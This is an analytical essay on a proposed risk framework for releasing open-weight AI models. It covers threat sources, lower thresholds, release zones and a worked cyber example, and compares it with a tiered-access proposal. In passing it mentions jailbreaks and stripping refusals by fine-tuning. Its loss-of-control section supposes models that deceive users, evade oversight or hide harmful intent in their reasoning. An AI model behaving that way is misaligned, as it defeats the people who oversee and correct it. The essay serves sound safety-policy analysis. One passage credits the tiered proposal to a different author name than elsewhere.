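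### Four things that determine the risk

Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to decide how much room to leave below the lines when the weights will be public:

- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, what they use it for, which rules apply and who oversees them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, including attackers, careless operators and faults in the model itself.
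- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without added safeguards, especially any ability that an attack cannot succeed without.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA check what their customers order.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The dimensions have no units, and Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four instead of a separate test for each.

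They are more specific about threat sources, which they divide into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build software around it; and well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise rival the original developer's. A provider can exclude some of these groups from a hosted service, but not from a public download.

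### Why the same capability should count for more

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for the same kind of attack, and anyone who gets past the developer's controls has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the controls on a hosted model stop 90% of them, 100 people get through and, on average, one succeeds. If the weights are public, all 1,000 can use the model and, on average, ten succeed. To keep the expected number at one, the developer could publish the weights only if the model gave each attacker no more than a 0.1% chance.

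The acceptable chance for the open model is therefore the acceptable chance for the hosted model multiplied by the share of attackers who get past the hosted model's safeguards. If half of them get through, the open model's limit is 0.5%. If they all get through, the two limits are the same. The argument depends on how strong those safeguards are, and Tse and colleagues accept that they are imperfect.

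The calculation also leaves out what defenders gain. Tse and colleagues think that open weights can strengthen societal resilience because defenders can adapt a model and run it themselves. They also think thresholds might rise over time as outsiders identify threats. Whether this reduces the overall risk depends on whether defenders or attackers adapt faster. In The Next Web's article on open-weight safety, Papadatos points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

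A developer following the framework could also count the same danger twice, because Tse and colleagues want it to measure what a well-resourced team could get out of the weights and also to apply a lower threshold. Suppose removing the safeguards and fine-tuning the model raises its score from 40 to 55. The developer can compare 55 with the usual threshold, or 40 with a threshold 15 points lower, but comparing 55 with the lower threshold would count the same 15 points twice. A developer that has already tested the fine-tuned version should lower the threshold only for what that test cannot capture: more people can use the model, nobody monitors them, and the developer cannot take it back.

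### Green, yellow and red

After the analysis, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and whatever monitoring is possible |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, restrict downloads, or offer an API while it evaluates a release of the weights |
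| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

The green zone is stricter than it may look, because it gives no credit for refusals that an attacker could train away.

The red row of the table for open weights restricts only release. Tse and colleagues say the red zone generally calls for restricting development as well, but this table has no rule for when to stop training. If someone finds that a published model belongs in the red zone, the remedy they give is an "ecosystem-level" response, but they do not explain what it would involve or who would lead it.

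### What is left of the yellow zone

Framework 2.0 manages yellow-zone risks with three tools, all of which require the developer to control users' access to the model. Tse and colleagues consider this requirement the sharpest difference between the two documents.

| Tool for a hosted model | Nearest substitute after a public download |
|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | Checks by the sites that distribute or run the model |
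| Filters on what goes into and out of an API | Removing dangerous material from the training data, or supplying filters that users can switch off |
| Oversight of where and how people use the model | Watching for altered copies, abuse of similar hosted models, and warnings from other companies |

The substitutes are weaker, as Tse and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Distribution sites can check who downloads from them, but restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy. Encryption that would let only authorised users run or modify a model has not been demonstrated at the scale of leading models.

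Tse and colleagues write at one point that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is hard to reconcile with their view that filtering training data, which also keeps its effect after release, is among the most durable defences. The difference matters for a yellow-zone model, because a developer that believed the first statement would have little reason to filter its training data.

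In practice, most of the options in the yellow zone avoid making the weights public. With an API, the developer can still use identity checks, filters and logs. With restricted downloads, only the identity check remains. Staged release is the exception because its last stage may be a full public download, which leaves the developer with none of these tools.

### One model worked through

Suppose a company wants to publish a model with strong cyber skills. It has one test of realistic attacks, scored from 0 to 100. For hosted models, it treats 40 as the yellow line and 70 as evidence that a model could cross a red line. It had to choose both figures itself. It then tests the versions that each of the four groups might use or make, and gets these invented results:

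| Version | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As released, with published jailbreaks | Ordinary users | 18 |
| Refusals removed with standard tools | Skilled developers | 31 |
| Fully retrained, with software for long attacks | Professional team | 46 |
| Long specialised training on private data | Well-resourced actor | 58 |

The framework's text requires the company to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract, so it must use the score of 58. It cannot argue that ordinary users reach only 18, because a more capable group could share its version with them.

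The text also rules out the green zone. Under the company's own yellow line, a score of 58 would be too high even for a hosted model, and the line for open weights has to be lower. The company therefore cannot publish the weights without restrictions for now.

Whether the model is yellow or red depends on how far the company lowers its red line for open weights, which is a matter of judgement. If it lowers the line by 10 points, to 60, the model is yellow. If it lowers the line by 15 points, the model is red and the release stops. Tse and colleagues explain why the line should be lowered but don't say by how much.

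Societal resilience could move the line again. If most businesses install security updates quickly, the company might argue for a higher line. But people anywhere can download the weights, including in countries whose hospitals run old software. Tse and colleagues do not specify whose resilience to measure. The cautious choice would be to measure the resilience of the least prepared society that the model could seriously harm.

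The company also has to decide how much testing to do. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard evaluation for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. If the best closed model scores 74, the company could call its own model well below the frontier and test it less, although its score of 58 is close to the company's red line. The whole framework applies only to models that approach or match the frontier, so the same model might fall outside it a year later without having become any safer.

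The strictest of these levels may also rarely apply. In October 2026, the eight highest-ranked models on a leading index were all closed, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). An open model could still lead in one dangerous skill, so the company should make the comparison separately for each kind of harm. It should also run its fullest testing whenever a model scores near the company's own red line, regardless of how competitors' models perform.

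If the company settles on yellow and offers the model through an API, it still has to decide when, if ever, to release the weights. The most natural reading is that the model must first qualify as green, either because defences have improved or because a new version scores lower after fine-tuning. But staged release is also a yellow-zone option, so the company could publish the weights as the last stage and claim to have complied.

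### Why there are no numbers

Tse and colleagues leave so much open partly because definitions and governance methods for open weights are still new, and experts do not agree on how to manage the risks. Another reason is that they expect developers, who have different tolerances for risk and release models in different circumstances, to reach different conclusions about the same model. They present the document as a foundation for others to build on.

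These are fair reasons not to set one number for every developer, but each developer could still be required to set its own before testing. Otherwise, the company in the example could see the 58, lower its red line by 10 points instead of 15, and call the result a holistic judgement.

Concordia AI already uses numerical scores on a platform that compares the risks of leading models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced in August 2026 that several models had crossed a "key threshold" on the platform. A score that works for comparing models may not be good enough for deciding whether to release one, but it would give developers a starting point.

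A numerical limit is useful for open weights only if it measures something that still holds after the weights are published. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes another developer's framework under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders with the same questions could check that figure, but it depends on the model refusing, so fine-tuning could make it meaningless. For open weights, Tse and colleagues' insistence on testing altered versions is more useful than a precise limit on how often the original model answers. A numerical limit on the altered version's score would be better still.

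### Leaving out loss of control

An earlier edition of the general framework, as summarised in AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, covers four kinds of risk: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks that arise when society adopts AI widely. Tse and colleagues' list of risks keeps only the first two. They found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights worsens the other two more than releasing the same model in closed form would, and they promise to add those risks if such evidence appears.

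This does not mean they consider loss of control unlikely. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists it among the four domains that Concordia's platform tracks across 15 developers, and in May 2026 Concordia's newsletter reported that safety there was stagnating. Their claim is about how open weights change the risk, and it has some merit. A model that deceives its users may do so wherever it runs, and a developer that keeps its weights closed may lose control of a model it uses only internally. Open weights also let more researchers look for the problem.

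But publishing the weights does change the developer's ability to respond. If a hosted model starts to evade oversight, the developer can switch it off, but nobody can switch off every copy of a public one. Tse and colleagues use this reasoning to justify lower thresholds for misuse, without waiting for evidence of a disaster. They also warn that fine-tuning by many people can produce unpredictable behaviour. By the same logic, a model that might resist control should face a lower threshold too. The evidence they are waiting for before lowering that threshold might come only from a model that somebody has already published.

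The omission of loss of control is also only partial. The red zone refers to Framework 2.0's red lines, including the one for loss of control, so crossing that line would still suspend a model's release. Elsewhere, Tse and colleagues warn that a model could form a harmful intention in its internal reasoning while its answers look harmless, and they want developers to disclose whether they monitor that reasoning. A developer could reasonably conclude that it has to test for loss of control, but would find no advice on how to adapt the test for public weights.

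### Whether Z.ai has agreed to follow it

The framework consists of recommendations and contains no pledge by Z.ai to apply them. It does not name anyone at Z.ai who could stop a release, set a date from which the company's models must comply, or place any existing model in a zone. Three Z.ai employees helped write it, which shows some interest within the company but does not commit Z.ai to anything.

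Even a promise would need checking. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the international safety commitments it signed in Seoul, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

Z.ai earns money from models whose weights it publishes, so it has an interest in rules that usually allow publication. The framework's vague parts would suit Z.ai, though they might equally reflect how little anyone knows. Other parts would be inconvenient for it, particularly the requirement to count maliciously fine-tuned versions. Concordia held workshops on the subject in Paris and Shanghai, and outside researchers, including Casper, commented on the text.

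The conflict of interest is easiest to see in the choice of example. Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3 to illustrate a well-chosen release channel, and write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, which came before the weights were published later that month, so it is evidence only of what the company planned. The example would have been much more useful if it had included the evaluation results and the zone they put the model in.

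Z.ai could fix most of this with its next model by publishing its yellow and red lines for open weights before testing, and the model's resulting zone before releasing the weights.

### Tiers based on demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary*, completed in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, also proposes intermediate forms of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Özcan and colleagues would keep most models fully open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank and other medical databases vet their users. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment, or sandbox, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues would not release a model that is unsafe in all of these forms.

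These tiers resemble the options in the yellow zone, but the burden of proof is different. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its developer can mitigate the risks. In Tse and colleagues' framework, crossing a yellow line triggers restrictions. The two approaches agree when the tests are clear but can diverge when the tests are weak. If a fine-tuned model scores 35 against a yellow line of 40, but the evaluators doubt that they found its full ability, a developer using the zones could classify it as green and report the uncertainty, while one using the tiers would have to resolve the doubt before opening the model.

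The proposals also differ on who should set the standard. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest safety cases, in which a developer states a precise claim about its model's safety, the evidence for the claim and the argument connecting them. Tse and colleagues leave more to the developer's tolerance for risk.

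Özcan and colleagues see such differences between companies as a central problem. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible high risk that Claude Opus 4 could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking. Özcan and colleagues have the better argument here, because one permissive developer can make a dangerous model available to everyone, however careful the others are.

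However, the tiers from Petropoulos and colleagues are no easier to apply. They set no thresholds, and they acknowledge that the institutes have different mandates and priorities. In 2026 the British and American institutes tested several open models only after publication, which is too late to choose a tier. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that a workable system will take time to develop and may move from voluntary efforts to binding law.

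Restricted downloads are a weak point in both proposals. If a developer gives the weights to 200 approved researchers, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. With 20 researchers, it is 18%. Approval can reduce the number of leaks, but a single leak makes the weights public permanently. A sandbox keeps the files with the developer, so it is the safer choice for any model that would do serious harm if it leaked, although it limits what researchers can do.

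Governments may eventually impose their own tiers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that China may introduce a graded system for open weights, while Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both open-source development and "security and controllability". If China writes such rules, regulators could use the zones as a structure, but they would have to supply the thresholds and the power to enforce them.
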